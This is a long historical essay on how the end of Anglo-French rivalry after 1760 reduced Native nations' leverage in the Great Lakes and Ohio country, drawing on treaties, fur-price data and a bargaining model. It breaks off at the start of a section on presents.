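# Native nations after the Seven Years' War: what became of their leverage when Anglo-French rivalry ended

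## The peoples, the empires and the end of French rule

In the mid-eighteenth century, the Great Lakes region and the upper Ohio valley were home to many self-governing Indigenous peoples, or Native nations. France and Britain both claimed the region, but neither could govern it. The two empires fought four wars in North America, in 1689–1697, 1702–1713, 1744–1748 and 1754–1763 (National Humanities Center, 2009, *The European Competition for North America*). The last was the American part of the Seven Years' War.

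During and between these wars, both empires made concessions to Native nations. A concession here means anything of value that an empire gave to keep a nation's alliance, trade or peace, such as cloth, tools, guns, powder, good terms of trade or promises about land. In September 1760 the French governor surrendered Canada to a British army, and only one empire was left to make concessions. What happens to the concessions a weaker party receives when the rivalry that prompted them ends? The question also interests people who think about advanced AI, since humans might one day live among several powerful AI systems whose rivalry then ended.

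The nations of the region were weaker than Britain in numbers and in the capacity to make guns and powder, but in their own country in 1760 they were not obviously weaker. The legal scholar Borrows (1997), in *Wampum at Niagara*, argues that they had power and choices of their own in these years and were nobody's dependants. He quotes a British colonial official who conceded that neither the English nor the French had ever conquered the Six Nations or the western nations, and that these nations considered themselves free people.

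### Nations, villages and leaders

The French called the Great Lakes and the lands around them the *pays d'en haut*, or "upper country". Odawas (Ottawas in many older records), Ojibwes and Potawatomis, who spoke Algonquian languages, lived there alongside Wyandots, who spoke an Iroquoian one. These nations had traded, fought and intermarried with the French for generations. To the south-west, in the Illinois country, lived Miamis, Weas, Kickapoos, Mascoutens and Piankashaws. They too had long been close to the French, and they lived too far from the British colonies for British troops to reach them, even during the war that began in 1763.

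Delawares (Lenape), Shawnees, Mingos and some Wyandots had moved into the upper Ohio valley earlier in the century to escape domination by the British, the French and the Six Nations. They felt no great attachment to France, but fought on its side in the 1750s because they wanted the British out. In 1758, around the time of the Treaty of Easton, they made a separate peace on the understanding that the British army would leave their country.

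The Six Nations were the Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, confederacy, whose homeland lay to the east in what is now New York. The Covenant Chain bound them to the British colonies and the Crown. Borrows describes it as an alliance of many nations in which no member gave up its sovereignty. Sir William Johnson, who headed the Crown's Indian Department in the north, managed the alliance for Britain. Most of the Six Nations tried to stay neutral in the Seven Years' War, though the Mohawks fought for Britain. The Senecas, the westernmost of the six, lived closest to the Ohio country and the lakes, and by 1761 they had become dissatisfied with the alliance.

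Native nations did not go to war or make peace as single bodies. Village leaders had to persuade their people, who could refuse. The historian Richard White used the term "middle ground" for the shared practices by which Native peoples and Europeans dealt with each other when neither could dictate to the other. *The alliance*, a chapter of his book on the subject (White, 1991), begins with the anthropologist Pierre Clastres's description of a chief who has no power to coerce and no means of giving orders. When war came in 1763, some Odawa leaders joined it, while others denounced it and stayed out.

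Witgen (2007), in *The Rituals of Possession*, shows that even names were not fixed. The same band might be Ottawas or Sauteurs (a French name for Ojibwes) at the villages where French traders and missionaries came, and Crees farther west. His evidence comes mostly from Lake Superior in the seventeenth century, so it may fit Detroit or the Ohio in 1760 less well. Still, empires faced much the same problem everywhere, because an official who had won over one village had to win over the next, then return the following year and do it again.

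### Two empires with different needs

Few French settlers lived in the interior. Small garrisons and traders lived at posts scattered along the lakes and rivers, among Native people who far outnumbered them. According to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Indigenous-French Relations*, France relied on its Native allies for both survival and the wealth of the fur trade. The posts stood by Native permission. eCampusOntario's *Week 10*, a course text with passages in a First Nations voice, describes the French building trading posts "as a convenience to us".

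In June 1671 a French emissary named Saint Lusson climbed a rise above the village at Sault Sainte Marie, planted a cross and a cedar pole with the royal arms, and claimed everything from Montreal to the Pacific for France. As Witgen points out, neither he nor the Jesuits who helped him knew where the Pacific was. A missionary, Claude Allouez, explained the ceremony to the audience, which came from fourteen nations by the Jesuits' count. He said little about sovereignty and described a mighty king, the father of their own French father, with warehouses full of hatchets, kettles and beads. Saint Lusson performed the ceremony for European rivals as a transfer of land, but Allouez's translation made it an offer of kinship. Witgen concludes that New France in the interior was more a set of relationships than a territory, and that colonial officials increasingly knew this.

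British colonists traded too, often in large quantities, but their numbers were growing and most of them farmed. In 1754 Benjamin Franklin proposed two new colonies between the Ohio River and Lake Erie. Among his reasons were the "many thousands of families that are ready to swarm, wanting more land" (text reprinted by the National Humanities Center). In 1750 an English mapmaker had told the king that the Ohio lands were as great a prize as any two nations had ever fought over, and "almost destitute of Inhabitants". Both men were trying to persuade, and Franklin also claimed that the Miamis would welcome English neighbours. Still, the traders' and farmers' interests did differ, because fur traders needed hunters to stay where they were, while farmers needed the hunting grounds for themselves.

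The nations nearest the colonies knew this from experience, since colonists had already displaced Delawares and Shawnees farther east. People around the lakes and in the Illinois country had mostly heard about it from others.

### Onontio, presents and wampum

The French governor at Quebec or Montreal held a Native title, Onontio, in addition to his royal commission. Onontio is Mohawk for "great mountain", a translation of the name of an early governor, Montmagny, and each of his successors inherited the title. The governor's Native allies called him "Father", and he called them his children.

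To European officials, the word "father" suggested obedience, but Native speakers meant something closer to a provider and peacemaker. Witgen accepts that Onontio had real power over his allies but says it rested on a mutual duty to protect each other's welfare. In White's account, the French faced the British colonies and the Iroquois to the east at the head of an armed Algonquian force. To the west, Onontio and his French and Algonquian chiefs ideally carried the calumet, the ceremonial pipe of peace, though White adds that Onontio did come armed and angry against children who disobeyed. He also settled quarrels among his children and supplied them with trade and presents. White argues that warriors answered his summons because he did these things for them the rest of the time.

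Presents were goods that an empire gave to Native leaders as part of diplomacy, usually cloth, tools, guns, powder and tobacco. Many British officers thought of them as bribes or charity. For the people who received them, presents renewed a relationship in which each side owed the other something, and a father who stopped giving had in effect given up that role. Presents also supported the leaders who took them. A chief who could not command needed to be generous, and he raised his standing by passing the goods on to his followers. That gave him a reason to stay on good terms with the giver. Presents were also given in return for the use of land. Borrows describes them as a necessary part of a diplomacy in which Native nations accepted gifts in return for letting others share their country. On that understanding, an empire that kept a fort but gave no presents was failing to meet its obligation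 for the use of the land.

Presents could also end a war. GKS's *Account of Minavavana's Speech, September 1761* gives that date for the Ojibwe leader Minavavana's speech to Alexander Henry, an English trader who had come to Michilimackinac, the post at the strait between Lakes Huron and Michigan. Minavavana said that young men had died fighting for the French king and that their spirits had to be satisfied, either by spilling the blood of the nation that had killed them or by covering the bodies of the dead, which people did by giving presents. Because the British king had sent no presents and made no treaty, he said, the king and the Ojibwes were still at war. He nevertheless let Henry stay, because Henry had come unarmed and to trade, and gave him a pipe to smoke. The wording comes from Henry's own book of travels, so single phrases may not be reliable, but the reasoning agrees with White's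 description of Onontio, who was supposed to cover the dead rather than avenge them.

Speakers in council needed an object to accompany their words, so they handed over wampum belts woven from shell beads, both to call for war and to offer peace. The belts then served as records, from which their keepers could recall an agreement years later. Borrows argues that historians who read only the written treaties miss half of each agreement, because the Native parties recorded their half in speeches, belts and later conduct.

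### From the surrender of Montreal to the Treaty of Paris

The last French war began in the Ohio country in 1754. By the late summer of 1760 British armies were closing on Montreal, and some of France's allies made their own arrangements. On 5 September the chief of the Huron-Wendat of Lorette, a village near Quebec, approached General James Murray at Longueuil. According to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Murray Treaty of Longueuil (1760)*, the resulting treaty placed the Huron-Wendat under British protection, gave them safe conduct home and spared them punishment for having fought. The nations of the upper lakes, hundreds of miles west, had no such treaty, and Minavavana complained of this a year later.

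Three days later the governor, the Marquis de Vaudreuil, surrendered Montreal and with it all of New France to General Jeffery Amherst, the British commander-in-chief in North America. The capitulation, printed in Canadian Studies Centre Ruhr's *Die Artikel der Kapitulationsurkunden von 1759 und 1760*, consists of fifty requests from Vaudreuil, each with Amherst's answer. The French troops at Detroit, Michilimackinac and the other western posts were to lay down their arms and not serve again during the war. The forts' artillery and ammunition went to the British.

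In Article XL Vaudreuil asked that the French king's "Indian allies" be allowed to keep the lands they lived on if they chose to stay, that nobody molest them for having fought for France, and that they have freedom of religion and keep their missionaries. Amherst granted all of this except the Catholic bishop's right to send new missionaries. Borrows takes the article as proof that both empires regarded the nations as autonomous, and as a promise not to reduce their territory. The wording supports the claim about territory better than the claim about autonomy. The next article gives the autonomy claim some support, because Amherst wrote there that the French, Canadians and Acadians who remained "become Subjects of the King" and wrote nothing of the kind about the Native allies. But his silence is weak evidence, since two generals settled the document in a hurry and, as Borrows accepts, no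 Native representative helped draft it. A few articles later Amherst also let the colonists keep their *panis*, the French term for enslaved Native people, unless they were prisoners of war.

Major Robert Rogers went west that autumn to take over the lake forts. He left Presque Isle, on Lake Erie, on 4 November, and according to Heritage Pursuit, a local history site, a party of Odawas near the Cuyahoga River refused to let him go on. He eventually got through, and a British garrison replaced the French one at Detroit before the end of the year. People there warned the newcomers that God had given the country to the Indians. In the St Lawrence valley, a British military government ran the colony while it waited for a peace treaty, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Capitulation of Montreal 1760*.

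The peace took more than two years. In 1762 France ceded Louisiana to Spain in a secret treaty. On 10 February 1763 Britain, France and Spain concluded the Treaty of Paris, and Portugal acceded the same day. No Native nation was a party. Under the articles in Canadian Studies Centre Ruhr's *Der Friedensvertrag von Paris, 1763*, France gave up Canada with all its rights over the land "and their inhabitants". It also ceded everything it possessed, "or ought to possess", east of the Mississippi, apart from New Orleans. France had only ever been a guest of the Native nations on much of that land, and they objected on this ground when the news reached the interior. In an April 1763 letter quoted by eCampusOntario, George Croghan, Johnson's deputy, reported to Amherst that they said the French "had no Right to give away their Country", because no nation had ever conquered them.

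The rivalry legally ended in 1763, but in practice it ended around the Great Lakes in 1760. Competition between the empires had depended on a governor at Montreal who could call a council, officers at the posts, storehouses of powder and cloth, and soldiers who might march. By the winter of 1760–61 France had none of these on the Great Lakes or the upper Ohio. A village leader whom a British officer had insulted could no longer take his complaint, or his furs, to Onontio. British conduct also fits the earlier date, since Amherst ordered cuts to presents in February 1761, two years before any treaty confirmed that Britain would keep Canada.

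French officers stayed on for some years in the Illinois country, which belonged to Louisiana and so fell outside Vaudreuil's surrender. Until the treaty, France might also have recovered Canada in the peace negotiations. Vaudreuil's Article XIII provided that everything would return to its former state if the treaty gave Canada back, but Amherst replied only that he would obey whatever his king had agreed. So for more than two years the nations of the lakes lived beside British garrisons with no French power to turn to, but with some reason to think that it might come back. *Historical Account of the Expedition Against the Ohio Indians*, an eighteenth-century British work reprinted by PA-Roots (2008), attributes the war of 1763 chiefly to alarm at Britain's growing power, heightened by the sight of the French "almost wholly driven out of America". It says that missing presents and new settlements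 could have moved only a few nations to war.

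## How Anglo-French rivalry gave Native nations leverage

An empire that claimed the Great Lakes and the Ohio country depended on Native help there. It needed Native warriors because it had few soldiers of its own in the interior. Its merchants needed furs, which Native hunters trapped and Native traders often carried. Its officers, messengers and boats needed safe passage past Native villages. A nation could hurt an empire by refusing this help, and hurt it far more by then helping the other empire.

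A party's outside option is what it can get elsewhere if a negotiation fails. In the 1740s, a village leader on the Ohio who quarreled with a French officer could turn to a trader from Pennsylvania, and one who quarreled with the trader could turn to the French. A governor who let an ally go lost its warriors and might then have to fight them, so he paid partly to keep them away from the enemy. That part of an ally's worth is its denial value. Each governor knew that his rival was making the same calculation, so each paid more than he would have without a rival.

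Colonial officials could respond quickly when Native people turned against the French. In the late 1740s some Wyandots near the Cuyahoga River, on Lake Erie, broke with the French and began attacking them. George Croghan, then a trader and later Johnson's deputy, reported this to Pennsylvania's council. In April 1748 he went to Logstown, a village on the upper Ohio, with a message and a present from the council. That August Conrad Weiser, the colony's interpreter, followed with a larger present.

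Native nations' leverage was vulnerable to failures of supply, because a threat to go over to the other empire carried weight only if that empire had goods nearby and would provide them. *The Minutes of a treaty held at Easton, in Pennsylvania*, published by New Jersey's government printer in 1758, records a speech by Thomas King, an Oneida chief, about such a failure on the Ohio. King said that when his people first heard the French were coming there, they asked the governors of Virginia and Pennsylvania to come too and to send war supplies so that they could keep the French out. Neither governor did, the British traders left, and the French arrived. People there then had to trade with the French because nobody else was selling. King called this the very cause of the Ohio nations' leaving the British side.

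King had other grievances. Colonists in South Carolina had imprisoned some Shawnees who were passing through on their way to fight another nation, and one of their leaders had died. The Shawnees complained to the French, who encouraged them to take revenge. In Virginia, soldiers had invited eight Seneca warriors to a store for provisions, taken their guns and killed two of them. King was speaking at a peace conference and had good reason to blame the other side for the war, so his account is partial. But it shows how a rival empire turned an ordinary injury into a strategic problem, since without the French nearby, the Shawnees would have taken their complaint to the people who had caused it.

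### The Treaty of Easton

King was speaking in October 1758, when the Ohio nations' choice mattered a great deal. General John Forbes was leading a British army west across Pennsylvania towards Fort Duquesne, the French post at the forks of the Ohio, where Pittsburgh now stands. Delawares and Shawnees had raided Pennsylvania's frontier for three years. At Easton, on the Delaware River, the governors of Pennsylvania and New Jersey met representatives of the Six Nations, the eastern Delawares and several smaller nations. The minutes list 507 people in all, many of them women and children, although the Canadian Encyclopedia's *Easton Treaty* counts more than 500 chiefs.

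Hardly any of the Native people at the 1758 Easton council came from the Ohio, so Pennsylvania negotiated with the Ohio nations through messengers, chiefly Pisquetomen, a Delaware leader, and Christian Frederick Post, a German missionary who spoke Delaware. Pisquetomen had visited Philadelphia that summer and told Governor William Denny that the Ohio nations had received no message about peace. Denny sent Post back with him. They returned with a reply from fifteen leaders, including Shingas and Beaver, who wanted the old friendship restored and asked that all the English colonies join in it. According to TribLive's *Treaty of Easton gives sides new hope for peace*, the western nations were willing to stop fighting if settlers kept off their hunting lands. The written reply mentions only peace and friendship, so if they set that condition, they did so in conversation.

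The Six Nations raised the issue of land at Easton. In 1754 the proprietors of Pennsylvania, the family who owned the colony's unsold land, had paid them 1,000 pieces of eight for a huge tract running from the Susquehanna to the Ohio. King said the payment covered only the part where colonists had already settled. He added that the warriors and hunters had objected to the sale in council, and that the Six Nations now reclaimed the rest as hunting grounds. Denny answered that the proprietors had already agreed to give it back, after some Six Nations leaders complained to Sir William Johnson in 1755. On 24 October the proprietors' agents signed a release for the reclaimed land, and the Six Nations confirmed the sale of the remainder.

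The Easton minutes contain no general ban on new settlements west of the Appalachians, though popular accounts often describe a promise broader than the release. *Treaty of Easton*, for instance, states that Pennsylvania and New Jersey agreed to found no more settlements there. Denny did affirm that the proprietors never took possession of land until they had bought it from the Indians, so for Pennsylvanians the release may have had much the same effect as a ban. The release did not bind Virginia, and King had just accused that colony's governor of settling on Native land for his own profit. The Crown promised little about land at Easton. Croghan attended as Johnson's deputy and witnessed the deeds, and Denny told the Ohio nations that the king would forgive them.

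The release went to the Six Nations, not to the Delawares and Shawnees who lived on the Ohio and whose warriors Forbes feared. Those Delawares and Shawnees benefited only as long as the Six Nations refused to sell the land again.

In return, Denny asked the Ohio nations to stop their raids, leave the French, go home to their own towns and keep away from Fort Duquesne. He warned them that the commander of the British army "treads heavy". ExplorePAHistory's *Governor Denny's Message to the Ohio Indians, Easton Treaty, 1758* explains the message as an attempt to stop them helping the French as Forbes closed in. Pennsylvania's officials also asked the chiefs at Easton whether to invite the Ohio nations to join Forbes against the French. The chiefs advised against it, because the Ohio nations had relatives by marriage among the Indians who fought for the French, and their own wounds had not healed.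 The most anyone could ask was that they "sit still and keep out of the Way". Denny took the advice. So in October 1758 Pennsylvania wanted almost entirely denial value from the Ohio nations, and it offered them peace, trade and goodwill in return for staying at home.

Most of them did stay at home. In late November the French blew up Fort Duquesne and left, and Forbes took the site without a battle. The Canadian Encyclopedia credits Easton and several other treaties with neutralising the French alliance in the Ohio valley, and *Treaty of Easton* likewise counts the loss of Native support as a large part of the fort's weakness. Both are probably right, but there were other causes. In August another British force had destroyed Fort Frontenac on Lake Ontario, through which the French supplied the Ohio, and Forbes had far more men than the garrison. The peace also had little time to take effect,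 since Pisquetomen left Easton with the peace belts on 22 October, about a month before the French withdrew. As he set out, Post arrived with news that a large French and Native force had attacked Forbes's advanced post at Loyalhanna and lost heavily, so some warriors were still fighting beside the French that month. The peace helps to explain why so few defended the fort in November, but not why the French were already short of food and men.

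The terms each nation got at Easton varied with its position. Teedyuscung, who led Delawares on the Susquehanna, asked the Six Nations for a deed to the land where his people lived. He compared himself to "a Bird on a Bough", unsure when he would have to fly. The Six Nations' delegates said they had no power to grant the deed and would take the request home to their great council. His older claim, that the proprietors had cheated the Delawares of land farther east, still awaited a decision from the king, who Denny said was far away and busy with the war. The Minisinks and Wapings gave up all their remaining claims in New Jersey for 1,000 Spanish dollars, after the Six Nations persuaded the governor to raise his offer from 800. Both groups also asked for the right to hunt and to peel bark for a cabin. The governor promised a proclamation telling his people to treat them as brethren, but asked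 them to stay away from the places they had raided.

These nations lived close to the colonies and had already stopped fighting by the time the talks began. The Ohio nations still had French neighbours, and they might listen to the Six Nations. A nation's ability to go over to France may not explain the whole pattern, because the tract that the proprietors returned was mostly unsettled and cost them much less to give up than farms in New Jersey would have.

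Native delegates also watched closely whether the British kept up their side of the exchange. Tokaaio, a Cayuga chief, complained that the English answered with shorter belts than they received, although they could manufacture wampum. When the council asked what it had left out, King told them, and its members handed over three strings of a thousand beads each to clear away the blood and cover the graves of the dead. King had less success with the presents, which included gunlocks but no guns, powder or lead. He politely supposed that somebody had forgotten them, but the omission may have been deliberate, because a hunter who needed ammunition to feed his family could also fire it at Forbes's soldiers.

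Presents also differ from promises about land because the empire can deliver them all at once. The people at Easton spent the whole of 25 October dividing up the goods, which nobody could take back afterwards. A promise to leave hunting grounds alone requires the empire to give something up every year, for as long as colonists want the land. Britain made that kind of promise while it needed help against Fort Duquesne, and would have to keep it after the fort had gone.

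### Evidence from presents and fur prices

A single treaty can show how Anglo-French rivalry gave Native nations leverage, but not how much they gained from it. Ideally, historians would measure that gain by comparing what Native nations received when two empires competed for them with what they received when only one was present.

Presents seem the natural evidence of Native nations' leverage, and the historian Wilbur Jacobs studied them for the years of sharpest rivalry in *Presents to Indians along the French Frontiers in the Old Northwest, 1748-1763* (1948). Total spending would be hard to interpret, however, because governors spent more on presents in wartime and would have done so even without fear of defection, since they needed more warriors. A rise in French spending after 1754 could reflect British competition or the number of men France had asked to fight. An empire's total also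 combines goods meant to win new allies with goods that kept up old obligations, and it reveals little about what any one village received. Separating these motives would require spending figures broken down by nation and year, along with a record of which nations were wavering.

Fur prices are easier to interpret because the Hudson's Bay Company, an English firm with a royal charter from 1670, kept unusually full accounts. It traded from posts on the shore of Hudson Bay, well north of the Great Lakes, and waited for Native traders to come to it, while French traders went inland to find them. The economists Carlos and Lewis used the Company's accounts to build an index of what Native traders received in European goods for their furs.

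The Hudson's Bay Company priced everything in a unit called the made beaver, worth one prime beaver pelt. At York Factory, its largest post, a blanket officially cost seven made beaver and a gallon of brandy four. Post managers could depart from the official rates, and the Company encouraged them to do so in its favour. How far they could do so depended partly on whether their customers could trade elsewhere. Carlos and Lewis note that when the French and the Company competed directly, Native traders played one off against the other.

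At Fort Albany the fur price index stayed close to 70 from 1713 to 1731. In 1732, as the French trader la Vérendrye moved into the region, it rose to 81, which meant about 16 per cent more goods for the same furs. At York Factory the index had settled at about 70 by 1724. It jumped in 1738, the year la Vérendrye opened a post in the area that supplied York Factory's furs. Fur prices kept rising at both posts afterwards.

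Beaver prices were also rising in Europe, where people were buying more hats. Carlos and Lewis attribute the better terms to both this demand and French competition, but the timing at the two posts fits French competition better than it fits the London prices they report. The average beaver pelt sold for 9.56 shillings in London in 1729, yet Native traders at Fort Albany got no comparable increase that year or the next. When their terms did improve, in 1732, the London price was only 7.12 shillings. In 1738 it was 8.32, almost the same as in 1735 and 1736, when York Factory was still paying the old rate. However, the Company may have been slow to pass on a higher London price, and two jumps that both involve the same French trader are a small sample. The later increases are harder to attribute to either cause, since London prices were above 12 shillings for much of the period from 1746 to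 1763.

The evidence has more basic limits too. Historians know much less about French prices, so they cannot trace how the two sides bid against each other. French traders had worked around the edges of the region for decades before la Vérendrye, so the comparison is between weaker and stronger competition. A better price for beaver was also a modest concession compared with a promise about land, and it went to people who faced few settlers. The figures indicate the direction of rivalry's effect on trade, and perhaps its rough size, but they do not measure how far rivalry could hold back settlers.

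Competition between the empires raised the price of beaver, the main export of Native nations in the fur trade, but it also helped to deplete the animals. Hunters responded to better terms by trapping more, and they killed beaver faster than the animals could reproduce. York Factory took in an average of 34,300 beaver pelts a year between 1740 and 1743, when competition was fierce, and 15,500 a year in the 1760s. Fort Albany took in only 3,600 in 1770. Carlos and Lewis estimate that beaver stocks fell to about half the level that would have given the largest sustainable harvest.

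Competition for furs also continued after the French surrender. Scottish and English merchants took over the Montreal trade and competed with the Hudson's Bay Company until 1821, when the Company merged with its chief rival. Carlos and Lewis (2001), in *Trade, Consumption, and the Native Economy*, describe fur prices rising from 1716 to 1770. A hunter near Hudson Bay could therefore still choose between buyers after 1760, while a village leader at Detroit could no longer turn to France as an alternative to Britain.

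### A bargaining example

Simple arithmetic helps separate the sources of leverage. The numbers below are yearly values in an arbitrary unit, invented for illustration, and nobody in the 1750s calculated this way.

Suppose Britain values an alliance with a certain nation at 100. The furs, warriors and safe passage the nation provides account for 30 of this. The other 70 is denial value, the benefit to Britain of keeping the nation from allying with France. France values the same alliance at 80. If the two empires bid against each other, France drops out at 80, and Britain wins the alliance by offering about that much, which leaves it a gain of about 20.

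Once France leaves, Britain has no rival to keep the nation from, so the denial value disappears and the alliance is worth 30 to Britain. There is also no rival bid to push the price up. If Britain and the nation split the value evenly, the nation gets 15. It has lost four-fifths of its income from the alliance, although it still offers the same furs and warriors.

That fall combines two separate losses. If France stopped bidding but the alliance was still worth 100 to Britain, an even split would give the nation 50, so losing the rival bidder takes away 30. Losing the denial value takes away another 35. The two losses need not happen at the same time. If France has no goods to offer this year but might come back, the nation has lost its outside option, but Britain still has some reason to keep it friendly. Nations around the Great Lakes were in roughly that position between the surrender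 of Montreal and the peace treaty.

So far the nation can only walk away. Suppose that it can also fight. If talks fail, it does harm *H* to Britain at a cost *c* to itself. Let *V* be the value of the alliance to Britain and *x* the payment. An agreement leaves the nation with *x* instead of −*c*, a gain of *x* + *c*. It leaves Britain with *V* − *x* instead of −*H*, a gain of *V* − *x* + *H*. An even split makes the two gains equal, which gives

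*x* = (*V* + *H* − *c*) / 2.

With *V* = 30, *H* = 60 and *c* = 20, the nation gets 35. That is more than the 30 the alliance is worth to Britain, so Britain ends up 5 worse off than if the nation did not exist. Britain still agrees, because a war would leave it 60 worse off. A nation can have this kind of leverage without a second empire, but it needs the means to keep fighting, and the Native nations depended on Europeans for guns and powder.

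It also depends on Britain knowing the numbers. If British officials believe that *H* is only 10, the formula gives 10, so they offer 10. This is less than the 15 that the nation would get with no threat, because the formula assumes war if the talks fail, and at these values war would hurt the nation by 20 and Britain by only 10. A nation that could stay at peace without an agreement would do better to drop the threat and hold out for 15.

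Suppose, however, that the nation knows the true figure is 60. It can accept 10 a year, or it can fight. A year of war leaves it at −20, which is 30 worse than accepting. If Britain learns the true value of *H* from the war, its next offer is 35, which is 25 a year more than before. The nation then makes up for the year of war after 30/25 = 1.2 years of peace. Britain is worse off for its mistake, because it could have had peace at a net loss of 5, but instead it suffers harm of 60 and still gives 35 a year afterwards.

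The payment lasts only as long as the threat. If *H* later falls to 20, perhaps because the army has stronger forts or the nation has less powder, the same formula gives 15 again. The nation would then have to decide whether a second war, on worse terms than the first, was worth fighting.

The example treats a nation as one bargainer with a single interest, although each village could hope that its neighbours would do the fighting while everyone shared the presents. It also assumes that Britain learns the right lesson from a war, when officials might instead conclude that they need a bigger army. Its most serious flaw is that it treats presents only as payment. The people who received them also saw a cut as an insult, and they might fight over it even when accepting it made more material sense.

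### What the leverage rested on

Historians disagree about how much weight to put on the two halves of that example, the rival empire and the nation's own strength.

Richard White set out the conditions for a middle ground most plainly in the preface he added to *The Middle Ground* (1991) twenty years later. An empire or state has to meet people who live without one. Power has to be roughly balanced between them, each has to want something the other has, and neither can muster enough force to make the other obey. Each side then tries to persuade the other by appealing to what it takes the other's values to be. It often gets them wrong, but a mistake that both sides accept can become a working custom. Blevins's summary of the book, also titled *The Middle Ground*, uses killings as an example. Europeans sometimes covered the dead with presents, as Native custom required, and Native leaders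 sometimes let the killer face punishment, as European law required.

A second empire is not among White's conditions for a middle ground, but it had an indirect effect. With the French close by, British officials had to persuade villages because using force would drive them to the French. In *What Is the Middle Ground, Anyway?*, Deloria (2006) highlights White's remark that whites on the middle ground "could neither dictate to Indians nor ignore them". The end of the rivalry most directly affected the second constraint. British officers in 1760 had no more power to command the Odawas than the French had had, but they had less reason to listen to them. Deloria suggests that middle grounds probably collapse when power shifts decisively to one side. Much of the dispute among historians is over whether power had shifted decisively in 1760 or the British only thought it had.

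White's account implies that Britain would try to dictate terms after 1760 and return to accommodation if it found it could not. His own history follows this pattern. In Blevins's summary, the middle ground recedes after the British victory, returns in a weaker form after Pontiac's War and collapses during the American Revolution. White knew the outcome when he framed the theory, so the match is only weak evidence for it.

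Jeremy Adelman and Stephen Aron gave imperial rivalry a larger role in their 1999 essay, *From Borderlands to Borders*. They used "borderland" for a region that several colonial powers contested. Native peoples there could bargain with each power, because each needed allies and none could shut the others out. When the powers agreed on borders and stopped competing, Native peoples had to deal with a single state on its own terms. The fall from 80 to 15 in the bargaining example represents this change. If Adelman and Aron are right, concessions around the lakes should have shrunk soon after 1760 and throughout the region at once, including in places no settler had reached. Any lasting recovery should have required a new rival to Britain.

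Pekka Hämäläinen and John Wunder replied that same year that this made Native power too much a by-product of quarrels among Europeans. Several later books have developed the objection. Michael McDonnell's *Masters of Empire* (2015) argues that the Odawas at Michilimackinac, who controlled the strait between Lakes Huron and Michigan and had relatives by marriage throughout the Great Lakes, used the French at least as much as the French used them. Michael Witgen's *An Infinity of Nations* (2012) extends his case about Lake Superior to much of the interior, which he argues remained a Native world. On this view, France was one useful neighbour among many. When it left, Native nations lost a supplier and an ally but kept the foundations of their power.

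Hämäläinen's own example is the Comanches. *The Comanche Empire* (2008) describes how they used horses, trade and raiding to dominate the southern plains and the Spanish colonies beside them. White accepts that no middle ground emerges in that book, and his own conditions for one suggest why, since one side could often compel the other. Comanche power kept growing for decades after France gave up Louisiana in 1762, which left Spain as the only empire claiming the land around them. However, the Comanches could still get guns that came from British traders farther east, and they faced a thinly peopled Spanish frontier, whereas the Delawares lived beside Pennsylvania.

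Historians who stress Native strength would therefore expect that Britain still needed Native consent after 1760 to hold its posts or set terms, even without a French rival. British concessions should have depended on local Native strength, and should have ended first where colonists were arriving in large numbers, which means the upper Ohio well before the upper lakes. The dates when settlers built roads and farms would matter more than 1760.

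Other critics object to White's picture of the French. *The Middle Ground* compares the villages without France to "planets without a sun", colliding because nothing held them in orbit. *How to Read the New Histories of Empire, Part 2*, an essay on the book, takes such passages as a defence of empire with a light touch, in which "alliance" is a polite name for French management. It points out that other historians have called the same peoples clients or subordinates of France. It also argues that many Native people in the Ohio valley wanted a firm boundary between themselves and the colonists, and that White has little sympathy for this. The essay is openly polemical, and Witgen's evidence on how little Onontio could command counts against the idea that France was in charge. But the essay's point about the boundary is a good one. A nation might receive generous presents and still lose what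 it cared about most, so counting presents and councils after 1760 could overstate how much leverage survived.

Each main position leaves one fact from the early 1760s hard to explain. If concessions depended only on Native strength, Amherst had no reason to cut presents in February 1761, because the nations of the lakes were about as strong that winter as the year before. Those who stress strength have to say that he misjudged it, as Britain does in the example when it takes *H* to be 10. Rivalry alone would have given Britain no reason to restore anything while France stayed away. To explain why it did, Adelman and Aron's argument has to include either the harm that Native nations could do without a French ally or a British fear that the French might return.

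## What Britain withdrew between 1760 and 1763

After the surrender of Montreal, General Amherst controlled almost every part of Britain's dealings with the Native nations. He commanded the soldiers occupying the western posts, and Johnson's Indian Department answered to him. *Holding the line* (Watson, 2012), a thesis on the army's policies towards Native Americans, explains that ministers in London wanted peace on the frontier at low cost and left the method to Amherst. Between November 1760 and the spring of 1763, he restricted ammunition, cut presents and kept garrisons in forts that many Native people had expected the British to leave. He believed trade would make up for the lost presents.

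### Powder and lead

Britain restricted ammunition first. An officer named William Walters had asked how much he should give to Native people. On 2 November 1760, eight weeks after the surrender, Amherst answered "the less the better". He explained that they could do no more mischief without it, because "they cannot now get any Ammunition Elsewhere". The French storehouses were gone, so a hunter went without ammunition if a British officer refused him.

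In the bargaining example, the payment a nation can get rises with the harm *H* it can do and falls with its own cost *c* of fighting. Keeping powder scarce lowers *H* and raises *c*, so it should have reduced what Britain had to pay for peace. But it also gave any nation that still had powder a reason to fight before its supply ran out. Amherst seems to have given this little thought, since he did not expect Native nations to fight.

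The Anglo-Cherokee War of 1758–1761, in the mountains west of the Carolinas, strengthened Amherst's confidence. On 1 August 1761 he wrote to Colonel James Grant, who had led the army against the Cherokees that summer, that Native people were "a Dastardly sett" who dared not face real danger. In a letter of 17 August, included in MosaicNC, a collection of North Carolina documents, Amherst wrote that he had no doubt Grant's "Chastisement" had made the Cherokees submit. He was already sending the Virginia and North Carolina troops home to save the Crown the expense.

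The next day, in his *Letter to Sir William Johnson* of 18 August, Amherst turned to the Six Nations, who were rumoured to be forming a league against the British. He asked Johnson to warn them that he would destroy them completely if they began hostilities, and he advised caution in giving out ammunition. The Mohawks of Canajoharie had tried to stop Johnson from travelling to Detroit, and Amherst compared them to the Cherokee leader Little Carpenter, who had tried to delay Grant. He thought both were stalling in order to do harm.

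Although this caution followed the Cherokee war, Amherst's letters express more contempt for Native nations than fear of them. In June 1762 he wrote that Native people had "neither the means, or opportunity of hurting us". He could despise them and still be cautious if he thought them harmless partly because they had so little powder. Watson adds that Amherst had never faced a large Native force. About 700 Six Nations warriors had gone with him to Montreal and persuaded France's former allies near the city to let his army pass, but Amherst credited the allies' consent to fear of his troops and the attraction of British goods.

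Amherst's officers applied the restriction unevenly. In October 1761 Captain Donald Campbell, who commanded at Detroit, told Colonel Henry Bouquet, his superior at Fort Pitt, that it would be impossible to keep Native people in good temper if they knew Amherst's views on powder. Campbell kept giving them powder, and in August 1762 he asked Bouquet for more. That September Amherst told Johnson to request in advance any powder he wanted to give as presents. A month later Croghan reported that Native travellers at Fort Pitt were asking for powder and that Bouquet would not supply it without an order from Amherst.

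### Presents

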